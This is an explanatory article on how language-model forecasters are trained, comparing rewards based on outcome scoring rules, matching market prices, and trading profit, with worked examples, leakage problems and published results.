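# Training AI forecasters on trading profit, scoring rules or crowd prices

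## How language model forecasters are trained and scored

A language model forecaster is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that answers questions about future events with probabilities. Any chatbot will do this on request, but developers fine-tune the model to get more accurate probabilities. They ask it thousands of questions, grade its answers, and adjust it towards the answers with better grades. Developers can compute the grade, called the reward, in three main ways: by scoring the forecast against what happened, by measuring how close it came to the crowd's probability, or by calculating the profit it would have earned in a market.

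By late 2026 the best AI forecasters are about level with the best people. An AI has won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion, though its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices.

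### Questions, contracts and prices

A binary question has two possible answers, yes and no, and a rule for deciding between them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The question date is 12 December 2023, and a forecaster may use only what people knew before then. The question resolved to yes on 14 March 2024, so the outcome, y, is 1. If the deadline had passed without such a flight, y would have been 0.

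Prediction markets such as Polymarket turn a question like this into a contract that pays 1 dollar if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. Suppose the contract's price, q, is 0.50, but the best estimate of the true probability, p*, from the available evidence is 0.60. A share is then worth 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60 on average, so a trader who knows this can expect to gain 0.10 by buying one. Buying pushes the price up, and remains profitable on average until the price reaches 0.60. If the price were 0.70, traders would expect to gain by selling. Trading therefore moves the price towards the traders' average belief, weighted by their money, which is why people read a price of 0.50 as the crowd's estimate of 50%. The accuracy of that estimate depends on who trades and what trading costs them.

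Developers have to build every reward from market prices and the eventual outcome, because nobody observes the true probability of 0.60.

### Scoring rules and calibration

Say that the model's forecast, p, is 0.70, and that the event occurs. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

(p − y)² = (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

If the event had not occurred, the score would have been 0.70² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. Answering 0.50 to every question always scores 0.25, so that is the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information. Because training maximizes reward, developers use the negative of the Brier score, or one minus the score, as the reward.

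The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the forecast of 0.70 gets a log score of −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it does not, where higher is better. The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event occurs after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, and a forecast of 0.001 would have been barely worse, at 0.998. The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 between those two forecasts, and a forecast of exactly 0 gets minus infinity. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

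A score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because an event sensibly forecast at 0.70 should still fail to happen three times in ten. An average over many questions is more informative, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of 100 questions resolve to yes. A forecaster who answers 0.50 every time has perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.25. A better-informed forecaster answers 0.80 on fifty of the questions, 40 of which resolve to yes, and 0.20 on the rest, 10 of which resolve to yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, and their Brier score improves to 0.16. A third forecaster splits the questions the same way but answers 1 and 0. This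 forecaster has the same discrimination as the second but worse calibration, and scores 0.20.

Researchers usually measure calibration separately by expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred, and average the gaps. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Polymarket and synthetic questions. On 1,265 later questions, one version of the model had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.043 for Polymarket's prices, and a Brier score of 0.192, compared with the market's 0.151. Since the model nearly matched the market's calibration, most of the remaining gap in Brier score probably came from discrimination, meaning that the traders were better at telling which events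 would happen.

### One training step

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe, includes a prompt about a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid. The model must use information available up to a given moment on 8 July 2025 and answer with a single number between 0 and 1. The prompt contains the market's name (Real Madrid), six summaries of reference articles, the resolution criteria and the market's closing time the following day. It omits the market price, so the model cannot simply copy it. The question resolved to no.

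A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different lines of reasoning and different final numbers. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, exploits this variation. The developer samples a group of answers to one question, computes a reward for each, and subtracts the group's average. Thinking Machines samples 32 forecasts per question, while Turtel and colleagues sampled 4 in their GRPO runs. Here is a group of four, with the negative Brier score as the reward:

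| Forecast | Reward if the event occurs | Minus the group average (−0.185) | Reward if it does not | Minus the group average (−0.385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.36 | −0.175 | −0.16 | +0.225 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.065 | −0.25 | +0.135 |
| 0.70 | −0.09 | +0.095 | −0.49 | −0.105 |
| 0.80 | −0.04 | +0.145 | −0.64 | −0.255 |

The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. It applies one number to the whole answer, including the reasoning, so a careless argument that ends on a lucky figure is reinforced as much as a careful one that ends on the same figure. To keep each update small, the method clips how far any token's probability can move the objective and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Standard GRPO also divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the standard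 deviation of the group's rewards, which matters for forecasting.

A single outcome can push the model toward a worse forecast. The true probability of the event in the table is 0.60, but training pushes the model most strongly toward 0.80 if the event occurs and toward 0.40 if it does not. Over many such questions, with the event occurring in 60% of them, the pushes average +0.015 for the forecasts of 0.50 and 0.70 and −0.015 for 0.40 and 0.80, which correctly favors the forecasts closer to 0.60. Forecasters need so many questions because these averages are far smaller than the swings from one question to the next.

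Thinking Machines trains for 128 steps, with 16 questions per step. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the average reward (one minus the Brier score) on 256 later questions rose from 0.7998 to 0.8294. Answering every question with the training set's base rate would have earned 0.7709. The reward was 0.8262 halfway through training and fell to 0.8071 at step 96 before recovering.

Some forecasters also search for information while forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live questions, treats the model's search queries as part of its answer and trains the model on them along with its reasoning. It does not train the model on the text that the search tool returns, because the model did not write it.

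### Keeping later information out

A language model's training text runs up to a knowledge cutoff. When a question concerns an earlier event, the model may recall the result, and the reward then reinforces recall rather than forecasting. Developers therefore prefer events from after the cutoff. Lee and colleagues count this restriction among the main difficulties of the field because it greatly limits the usable data. The cutoff can also be uncertain. Thinking Machines reports an early-2025 cutoff for Qwen3.8, based on the model's own answers and without confirmation from its publisher.

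Training and test questions are also split by date. Thinking Machines trains on events that closed before 20 October 2025, tests on events first observed on or after that day, and drops the 49 events that straddled it. Turtel and colleagues also trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes made it overfit to outcomes it had already been trained on. Thinking Machines makes two passes over its questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first.

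Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call the recall problem parametric leakage and distinguish it from feature leakage, in which the evidence given to the model contains later information. Feature leakage is hard to stop. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports on Google searches for 393 resolved questions, using a filter meant to exclude anything after the question date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Later information gets through the filter because old pages are updated and sidebars link to newer stories. A model forecasting from leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than always answering 0.50. With pages that leaked strongly, its score was 0.10, which would look like outstanding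 skill to anyone unaware of the leak.

Search rankings can leak information about later events even when the pages themselves are old and unaltered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to dates before 2020. It returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which the researchers judged relevant to that query only because a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

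The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. If a researcher gathers resolved questions in June, a question about whether a minister will resign by December can be among them only if the minister has already resigned. A model could therefore learn to answer yes to questions of that form without weighing any evidence. To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose original closing date had passed when they built their test set. They also had another model, OpenAI's o3, flag questions whose news stories contained information from after the forecast date. Live questions, such as those *FutureWorld* uses, avoid most of these problems because the answer does not yet exist when the model forecasts, but the model receives no reward until the questions resolve.

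### Three rewards for one forecast

The same forecast can be scored under all three rewards. In this example, the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60, the forecast is 0.70, and the event occurs.

The forecast's Brier score against the outcome is 0.09. Turtel and colleagues and *FutureWorld* both train on the negative of the Brier score.

Crowd matching scores the forecast against the market price instead of the outcome. The squared distance between them is (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04, whether or not the event occurred. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a version of this reward for small Qwen models, trained on 512 high-volume Polymarket questions. This version replaces the squared distance with the log score and uses the price q in place of the outcome y: q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when the forecast p equals q.

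The profit reward is calculated by turning the forecast into a trade. Since 0.70 is above the price, the model buys one share for 0.50, collects 1 when the event occurs, and makes 0.50. Turtel and colleagues used nearly the same rule to test finished models, not to train them, and charged an extra cent per trade for fees and slippage.

| Measure | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
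| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Squared distance from the price (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Profit on one share held to resolution | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The last row is resolution profit, where the model holds the share until the event is decided and the payout depends on the outcome. The model can also sell early. If it buys at 0.50 and sells the next day at 0.65, it makes a resale profit of 0.15 whether or not the event happens.

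## The case for scoring forecasts against outcomes

Supporters of outcome scoring argue that the event itself is the only training target that cannot lead a model to reproduce the crowd's mistakes. In the earlier example, the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.60. A model trained to match the crowd learns to answer 0.50, and more training doesn't correct this. If developers score the model on outcomes instead, it earns the best average reward by answering 0.60, because about 60% of questions like this one resolve to yes, so it can become more accurate than the crowd.

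For an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Amit Levy trained small models on Polymarket prices after finding outcomes too noisy. A later essay, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, explains why Levy switched to outcomes. Training on prices gave quick and stable progress but brought "limits and biases", and training on heavily traded markets carried over poorly to other questions. Levy guesses that people write so much online about the events behind these markets that the model learns to look up a forecast instead of working one out. This is one developer's experience and not a controlled comparison, since Levy gave the model better search tools at about the same time.

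Outcomes are a noisy training signal because an event with a probability of 0.60 still resolves as 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Levy replies that ordinary language model training has the same difficulty. A model that predicts the next word sometimes loses reward for an excellent prediction because the writer made a typo. Developers make progressively smaller updates during training so that this noise averages out.

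Outcome labels can also be wrong, because somebody has to decide what happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide outcomes from news published after the forecast date, without seeing the forecasts. The paper discards events the model could not settle with confidence and treats its remaining errors as noise. That is reasonable if the errors fall evenly in both directions. If the second model tended to miss events that got little press coverage and marked them as "no", the forecaster would learn to give probabilities that are too low.

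### Why the true probability scores best

The case rests on strict propriety: the true probability must have a better expected score than any other forecast. For the Brier score, this takes three lines of algebra. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event occurs, which has probability p*, and p² if it does not. The expected loss is therefore:

p* × (1 − p)² + (1 − p*) × p²

= p² − 2 × p × p* + p*

= (p − p*)² + p* × (1 − p*)

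The second line multiplies out the first, and the third adds and subtracts the square of p*. Only the term (p − p*)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. If the true probability is 0.60, a forecast of 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.24, and forecasts of 0.50 and 0.70 both have an expected loss of 0.25.

The log score's expected value is p* log p + (1 − p*) log(1 − p). Its slope, meaning how fast it rises as the forecast p increases, is:

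p*/p − (1 − p*)/(1 − p) = (p* − p) / (p × (1 − p))

The denominator is positive for any forecast between 0 and 1, so the expected score rises until p reaches p* and falls after that. In the example, the expected score is −0.693 for a forecast of 0.50, −0.673 for 0.60 and −0.696 for 0.70.

The Brier reward has a slope of 2 × (p* − p). Both rewards therefore push the forecast towards the true probability, but the log score's slope is twice as steep as the Brier score's at a forecast of 0.50 and about fifty times as steep at 0.01.

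The term p* × (1 − p*) is the loss that remains even with the best possible forecast. The forecaster can reduce it only by finding more evidence. Suppose a search would reveal which of two equally likely situations holds, one where the event's probability is 0.90 and one where it is 0.30. Without the search, the best forecast is 0.60, with an expected loss of 0.24. After the search, the expected loss is 0.09 in the first situation and 0.21 in the second, or 0.15 on average. A model that can search therefore earns more reward by searching well, even though the reward depends only on the final forecast.

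### Why correct answers are not enough

A simpler reward would give one point for a correct yes-or-no answer. If the true probability of yes is 0.60, a model that answers yes scores 0.60 on average whether its forecast is 51% or 99%, so the reward does nothing to correct exaggerated probabilities.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested training on outcomes in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their questions are open-ended, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives one answer and its confidence, c, that the answer is right. Under an adapted Brier score, a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², so a model that always reports zero confidence scores 0. The researchers trained with three rewards: one point for a correct answer, the adapted Brier score,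 and the sum of the two.

The model trained only on correctness had a negative Brier score on the validation questions, and it would have scored better by reporting zero confidence every time.

The model trained only on the Brier score had a different problem. It answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of its samples. Under this formula, a model gains almost nothing by making an unlikely guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.19 one time in ten and loses 0.01 the other nine times, for an average of 0.01, while "Unknown" earns 0. Adding the point for correctness raises the guess's average to 0.11, and because that point does not depend on the stated confidence, the model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples. Accuracy was higher than with the Brier score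 alone, and the Brier score was just as good.

Yes/no questions do not have this problem, because the model only has to supply a probability. Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone for the 2,000 yes/no questions in their final training set. The finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025.

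### Training on evidence gathered in advance

The first large experiments gave the model a fixed set of news and trained only its reasoning. Turtel and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 more that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model headlines published before that date.

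Their best version combined seven forecasts per question and had a Brier score of 0.190 on the test questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, which is probably ten to a hundred times larger, scored 0.202. The best version's lead over o1 was statistically significant, but the lead of a second version, which scored 0.192, was not. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market, which scored 0.151. Traders could use much more information than headlines, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. Simulated bets based on the model's forecasts made a profit even though the market was more accurate.

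*Future-as-Label* used the log score to train Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates up to January 2025. Every test question had a later forecast date. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and cut the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger and did not have this training, scored 0.211. To check whether repeated sampling would do as well, the researchers also took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, which scored only 0.239. These gains are large, but the untrained model had a lot of room to improve, since always answering 0.50 would have scored 0.25.

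*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, started from a stronger system. Mantic's research agents first collect and summarize information on a question. The forecasting model, GPT-OSS-120B, then describes when the event might happen as a weighted mixture of scenarios, from which the system calculates the probability that it happens before the deadline. Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward.

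Mantic reports the result on Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled log score on which answering 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right outcome scores 100. On questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, just above Gemini 3 Pro. A version without the research and the scenario tools gained only 3 points from training. One weakness of the comparison is that the training questions ran to December 2025. Some of their outcomes came after the test questions had resolved, and the model could have learned about the test period from them.

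Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggests this is because the Brier score is bounded between 0 and 1. Suppose a group of sampled answers includes forecasts of 0.05 and 0.001, and the unlikely event occurs. Their log scores differ by 3.9 and their Brier scores by 0.10. If the forecasts were 0.40 and 0.60 instead, the log scores would differ by 0.41 and the Brier scores by 0.20. A single surprise can therefore count about ten times as much as an ordinary question in a training update that uses the log score, but only about half as much in one that uses the Brier score.

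*Future-as-Label* treats heavy penalties for confident mistakes as a benefit because they teach the model caution. The model's forecasts had to stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the log-score loss on any one question to 6.9. With this limit, the model improved steadily throughout training.

### Training the search as well

A model that reads a fixed summary cannot learn to find better evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to search a dated news archive, read articles, run calculations and then forecast. They also reused events at different dates, which gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events. If a question stayed open for two months, for example, the model could forecast it in the first week and again in the last, using the news available at the time. Both forecasts would be scored against the same outcome.

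Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so the researchers used the multi-class Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. It runs from 0 to 2 and is not comparable with the binary scores above. On 230 later events, spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. The base model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0.731 before training and 0.626 after it. Training on the same 1,028 events with one date each lowered its score only to 0.668. The benefit of several dates was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the close, and fell to 0.017 for those made in the last three days. After training, the model's log score was still 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 before.

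Ye and colleagues then tested how much of the gain came from better searching and how much from better judgment. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and asked several models to forecast from each set without searching. Every model did better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no part in the training. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Training improved the search, but most of the gain came from better turning the evidence into probabilities.

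In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let the model search the web during training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model had up to ten turns and three searches per question, and filters removed pages published after the forecast date. The reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model never submitted a forecast. The researchers hid the market price because they had found that every model that could see it converged on the crowd's forecast.

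Training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Training also cut attempted searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this drop as discipline, since the model repeated fewer failed queries and reasoned more from the information it had. Part of the drop may have occurred simply because the untrained model was attempting more searches than the limit allowed.

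On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and cost about 5% as much. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 0.50 every time, and the crowd scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers left out those the market priced below 0.10 or above 0.90. The result still shows a small model catching up with a large one, though neither forecast these questions well without the market price.

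### Five scoring rules compared

The same forecast earns the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, so in theory a developer could use any of them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice matters in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward. Every run used the same starting model, 7,076 news questions, optimizer and settings, with 200 training steps and eight sampled answers per question.

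For all five rules, the slope of the expected reward is (p* − p) multiplied by a positive weight that depends on the forecast. This is enough to make them proper, because a positive weight never changes the direction of the push. The rules differ in where the weight is large:

- The Brier score has the same weight everywhere.
- The log score has the most weight near 0 and 1.
- The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), has almost three times as much weight at 0.50 as at the extremes.
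- Beta(2,8) belongs to a family of rules whose weight follows a beta distribution, and its weight peaks at 0.125.
- Beta(8,8), from the same family, concentrates its weight around 0.50.

The researchers tested each model on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question. The last column shows AUC, a measure of discrimination. It is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that did not.

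| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

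All five rewards produced a statistically significant improvement in the Brier score. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because its training signal is more than a thousand times weaker at a forecast of 0.10 than at 0.50. Only 27% of the training questions resolved to yes, so many good forecasts were low. The other four rewards had similar scores, and their order depended on the test method. Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score when the test used one forecast per question instead of five.

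Turtel and colleagues also estimated the source of each improvement, using a statistical model that divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is how much forecasts vary with factors relevant to the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean that training made that part worse.

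| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias was the largest gain, or tied for the largest, under every reward. Training also shifted the forecasts downward, so much of what the models learned was probably that events in questions like these usually don't happen by the deadline. Knowing this is useful, but it takes less skill than identifying which events will happen.

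For the spherical and beta rules, each profile comes from a single training run. Training involves random choices, so another run with different choices could have produced a different model. The runs also used different amounts of computation, because answers averaged 2,692 tokens with Beta(8,8) and 363 with the spherical score. The researchers did not tune the settings separately for each rule.

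When the log and Brier runs were repeated with three seeds each, the log-trained models averaged a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662, reversing the order of the first runs. Individual runs ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 for the log score and from 0.1635 to 0.1682 for the Brier score, so neither reward clearly produces more accurate forecasts. As in the first runs, the Brier-trained models had more information, and the log-trained models had less noise and less bias.

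This difference matters when choosing between the Brier and log scores, because averaging several forecasts removes noise but cannot add information. In the original runs, the Brier-trained model led by only 0.0005 when the researchers scored its forecasts one at a time, and by 0.0017 when they took the median of five forecasts per question. A developer who can sample many forecasts therefore has some reason to train on the Brier score, while the log score suits a system that acts on a single forecast.

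## The case for matching the crowd's probability

A market price pools what many traders know, and developers can train on it without waiting for the event to resolve. Training on prices also avoids most of the noise in outcomes. If an event's true probability is 0.60, the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is at least 0.40 away from it. A price of 0.50 is only 0.10 away, and many real prices are closer.

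Suppose the four sampled forecasts from the GRPO example, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, are rewarded by their negative squared distance from a price of 0.50. After subtracting the group average, the four pushes are +0.025, +0.035, −0.005 and −0.055, whether or not the event occurs. With outcome rewards, each push averaged only 0.015 in the right direction, while a single question could produce a push as large as 0.255. The price reward is steadier, but it pushes the model toward 0.40 and away from 0.70, although 0.70 is closer to the true probability.

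Prices are also more plentiful than outcomes, since a question that stays open for two months has one outcome but a new price every day. Xu and colleagues add that training on outcomes alone may lead a model to answer with base rates in some setups. Training on open questions also avoids most leakage.

### What a model learns from prices

If the prompt omits the price, the model has to infer it from the evidence. Suppose that questions with similar news are equally likely to have a price of 0.40 or 0.56. The expected squared distance from the price is then:

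½ × (p − 0.40)² + ½ × (p − 0.56)² = (p − 0.48)² + 0.0064

The best report is 0.48, the expected price given the evidence. The log score version has the same best report because the price is only a weight in that formula.

The expected price may still differ from the true probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that squared error against a stand-in for the outcome is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true probability. Price errors that average out to zero therefore don't bias the model's forecasts, but if prices are consistently 0.10 too low, the model learns to forecast 0.10 too low.

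Witkowski and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on human forecasters in a geopolitical tournament. In place of outcomes, they used the average forecast, pushed away from 0.50 because such averages tend to be too cautious. They then tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs, using between 1 and 30 questions. Scoring against the crowd was slightly more reliable for up to four questions, and scoring against outcomes was more reliable after that. With 30 questions, they estimate that the crowd method picked the better forecaster 73% of the time and the outcome method 82%. The experiment ranked people rather than training models, but it shows the same tradeoff, in which the crowd's lower noise helps most when data is scarce.

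### Levy's experiments with Polymarket prices

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy first measured how much noise harmed training on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these problems in three ways. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. In the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage and flipped a weighted coin, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. In the third, the reward depended only on whether the model used the right format.

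After 512 examples, the first version solved about 75% of the problems and the format-only version about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged 65% over several runs, so the noisy reward was no better than one with no information about the answers. This comparison makes training on prices look better than it should, because the first version trained on exact answers and no market supplies exact probabilities. More examples would also have given the noise more chance to average out.

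Levy then trained on current Polymarket prices. Each prompt included a short news summary written by another model. The table shows the average log score against the market price, where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
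| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

The small models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model. However, these scores measure agreement with Polymarket, not the accuracy of the forecasts. The best possible score, achieved by matching the market price exactly, is −0.69 at a price of 0.50 and −0.20 at a price of 0.95, so part of the gap from zero that remains after training is due to the market's own uncertainty.

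The larger models did not outperform the smaller ones, which Levy attributes to the thin summaries. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, Levy's later account, reports that performance plateaued at a level that depended on the summary's length.

Levy also trained models on outcomes, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. This is limited evidence for training on prices, because the two sets of runs differed in more than the reward. The outcome runs used questions from other sites and gave the model old versions of Wikipedia articles to search instead of a summary. They also kept the step in GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation, which Levy says, in a note added in October 2026, weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. Levy's later models, which had better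 search tools, did learn from outcomes.

### Why pure matching stops at the crowd

A model trained only to match prices loses reward when it uses evidence that the traders missed, so Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should use prices alongside outcomes.

Consistent errors by traders limit the accuracy of a model trained on their prices, but random errors can average out. Suppose the true probability for one kind of question is 0.60, and thin trading leaves half of the prices at 0.52 and half at 0.68. A model that can't tell the two groups apart learns to answer 0.60, which is more accurate than any of the prices it trained on. If every price were 0.08 too low, it would learn to answer 0.52.

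Matching the crowd would also be valuable on the many questions that have no market. This is probably the best reason to train on prices, but it depends on the skill carrying over to those questions, and Levy found that training on heavily traded markets carried over poorly.

A model that reproduces the market price also can't help to improve it. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) looked for the best mix of market prices and their own system's forecasts. On a set of heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the best mix gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. The mix works because the system and the traders make partly different mistakes, which cancel out. A perfect imitation of the price would repeat the traders' mistakes, so mixing it with the price would just return the price.

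### Matching a later price

Lee and colleagues suggest that a price from some time after the forecast can be a better target than the price on the day. They use the SpaceX question, asked in December and resolved in March, and imagine that the results of a test arrive in February. Suppose the test has an even chance of success, and that the flight's probability is 0.90 after a successful test and 0.30 after a failed one. The true probability in December is then 0.60. If the traders give the test only a one-in-three chance, the December price is:

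⅓ × 0.90 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.50

By February the traders know the result of the test, so the price is either 0.90 or 0.30. Over many such questions the February price averages 0.60, so a model trained with squared loss against that price learns to answer 0.60 in December. The February price is also less noisy than the outcome, since it is always 0.30 away from the right December answer, while the outcome is 0.40 or 0.60 away.

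A later price corrects only the mistakes that traders have discovered by then. If they priced the flight at 0.80 after a successful test instead of 0.90, the average later price would be 0.55, and the model would learn to report 0.55. It would also learn any predictable movement in the price. If enthusiasm regularly raised prices between December and February, the model would score best by including that rise in its forecast, just as a trader who planned to resell would take it into account.

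Matching the crowd's probability lets developers train on questions that are still open, particularly those whose price has moved close to 0 or 1. Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues propose training a model to match its own forecast from a later date, when more news is available. That would extend training to questions too vague for a market, such as whether COVID vaccines will effectively prevent COVID, but the model would also learn any errors in the later forecast.

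### Blending the price with the outcome

A blended target gives the price a weight of α and the outcome the remaining weight, so the target is αq + (1 − α)y. Since the outcome averages p*, the expected squared loss is:

(p − [αq + (1 − α)p*])² + (1 − α)² × p* × (1 − p*)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the best report is αq + (1 − α)p*. With a weight of 0.3, a price of 0.34 and a true probability of 0.30, that is:

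0.3 × 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.312

The price is off by 0.04 and the best report by only 0.012. The blend adds this small bias but cuts the second term, which measures the noise in the target, from 0.21 to about 0.10. If the price is right, the blend reduces noise without adding bias.

Developers can get the same best report by adding two rewards, weighted 0.7 for the outcome and 0.3 for closeness to the price. Lee and colleagues propose a combination of this kind, with less weight on the price in markets with few participants and none when a question has no market.

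In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) used a blend to forecast whether announced takeovers would go through. Merger arbitrage means buying shares in the target company after the announcement, usually for a little less than the offer, to profit if the deal closes. The share price implies a probability of a good result for shareholders. If the offer is $50, the shares trade at $46, and they would fall to $30 without a deal, that probability is (46 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.80.

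The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written analyses and target probabilities for past deals. They worried that targets of exactly 0 or 1 would make the model overconfident, especially early in a deal, so they blended each deal's outcome with the market's probability. The market's weight was 0.3 at the announcement and fell smoothly to zero as the deal approached its end. They took the market's probability from seven days after the forecast date because trading is noisy right after an announcement. If the market gave a deal a 0.80 probability of completion and the deal later collapsed, the first target for failure was 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76.

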